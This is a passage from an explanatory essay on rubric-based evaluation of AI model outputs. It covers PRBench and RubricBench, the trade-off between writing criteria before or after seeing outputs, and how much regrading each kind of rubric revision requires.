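with a minimum of zero. An attempt that meets half of the critical criteria and all the non-critical ones scores 0 under the old rule and 0.5 under the new one. An attempt that meets all the critical criteria and half of the others rises from 0.5 to 0.85. No criterion has changed in either case, so a team that wants stable scores has to freeze the formula along with the list.

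The rubrics in *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a large benchmark of legal and financial questions, are harder to classify. For the benchmark, 182 professionals wrote 19,356 criteria for 1,100 conversations. After each conversation, an expert wrote a rubric for grading a model's reply to the final message. The paper's section on writing rubrics describes criteria written for each prompt and doesn't mention showing experts a reply to that message. But in the roughly 30% of conversations with several turns, the expert had already read a model's earlier replies, so those criteria aren't strictly a priori. For example, an expert who had just seen a model apply the wrong state's law might add a criterion about jurisdiction.

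The conversations and criteria are public, so researchers could check whether rubrics for longer conversations list more faults than rubrics for single questions. They would have to account for differences between the questions, since experts used the extra turns to add context.

These rubrics also include criteria with negative weights, which deduct points for specific faults. One penalizes discussing a section of the US tax code that is irrelevant to the question. Such criteria let experts list likely mistakes in advance, but only those they can imagine or have already seen.

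Independent experts who reviewed the finished criteria agreed with 93.9% of them. In the business benchmark, annotators rated every automated rubric as acceptable or mainly acceptable, yet their own rubrics often led to quite different scores. Approving a criterion is much easier than thinking of one, so high approval shows that a list is reasonable but not that another expert would have written a similar one.

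### What each practice protects and gives up

| Practice | Example | What it protects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts edit a draft while viewing outputs | Teaching chatbot | The chance to catch unexpected faults | Independence from the system under test |
| A model adds to a baseline and drops nothing | Ling and colleagues | The product's original requirements | The chance to remove a bad criterion |
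| Writers see only the instruction | *RubricBench* | Equal treatment of the answers compared | Faults that people notice only in outputs |
| Writers also see an expert's solution | Patel and colleagues | Independence from the model's answer and the judge's score | Independence from one expert's approach |
| Builders repair rubrics on trial outputs | Gandhi and colleagues | Independence from the competing systems | Faults missing from the trial outputs |

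Whether to fix criteria in advance or revise them after seeing outputs depends on what the scores are for. A team improving a single chatbot has no competitor to treat unfairly and loses most by missing a fault, so it should let experts revise the criteria and give them the means to test their edits. A public ranking needs criteria that nobody can accuse of being built around the winner, which writing them before seeing any outputs provides. Criteria written this way can miss faults, but that matters fairly little if raters only pick the better of two answers. It matters more if the benchmark reports a pass rate, because a missed fault inflates the rate.

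Testing rubrics on trial outputs and correcting them is the best compromise for most benchmarks with the resources to do it. It would work even better if some of the trial outputs came from real systems outside the comparison, since these make mistakes that people wouldn't think to include in outputs they write themselves.

Outputs can still influence a benchmark through the choice of tasks and answers, even when the people writing the criteria don't see them. To catch judges that reward appearances, *RubricBench* looked for pairs in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, among other signs of difficulty. A judge's accuracy of 58% on this benchmark therefore doesn't describe how it would do on ordinary answers. Akyürek and colleagues used the average scores of the models they were testing to select the hardest half of their questions. The best score in finance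 is 0.51 on all the questions and 0.39 on the hard ones. Choosing tasks this way has much the same effect as dropping the criteria that every system meets.

### Regrading after a revision

When a team changes its criteria, scores from before and after the change are no longer comparable. Ling and colleagues report that product teams use their rubrics to track models over time and spot declines. If a criterion becomes stricter between two releases, the newer release can score lower without being worse. To check whether the model has declined, the team has to regrade the older answers with the new rubric. Gandhi and colleagues avoided this problem by finishing their repairs before scoring any agents.

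If the grader recorded a separate verdict for each criterion, changing the criteria may not require regrading everything. How much the grader has to redo depends on the kind of change.

| Change | Answers that need a new verdict |
|---|---|
| Criterion kept | None |
| Criterion dropped | None, though the total changes |
| Criterion loosened | Those that failed it |
| Criterion tightened | Those that passed it |
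| Criterion added or replaced | All |

In the invented cereal example, four of the ten answers had failed the sugar criterion before the evaluator loosened it, and all ten need a verdict on the added criterion. The evaluator therefore makes 14 new checks, compared with 40 for regrading everything. Evaluators can't take this shortcut if they recorded only a single overall grade, such as the thumbs-down in EvalGen.

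A team can safely reuse old verdicts only if the grader still applies the unchanged criteria in the same way. The team can check this by regrading a sample of the previously graded outputs as control items. If it has switched to a different judge model, it should regrade everything, since the new model may apply the same criteria differently.

Adding a criterion takes more work the larger the benchmark is. Akyürek and colleagues tested 20 models on 1,100 conversations, so adding one criterion to every rubric would require 22,000 new verdicts, even with only one answer per model and conversation. A model judge can do this easily, but a person who needed 30 seconds for each verdict would take more than 180 hours. The same change to HealthBench would require 5,000 new verdicts for each model kept in the ranking. Benchmark builders who rely on human graders therefore have a strong practical reason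 to freeze their criteria early.

Regrading also requires the old answers. A team that saved only the scores may be unable to generate the answers again, because companies withdraw models. If so, it can't apply the new rubric to them and should start a new series of scores instead of extending the old one.
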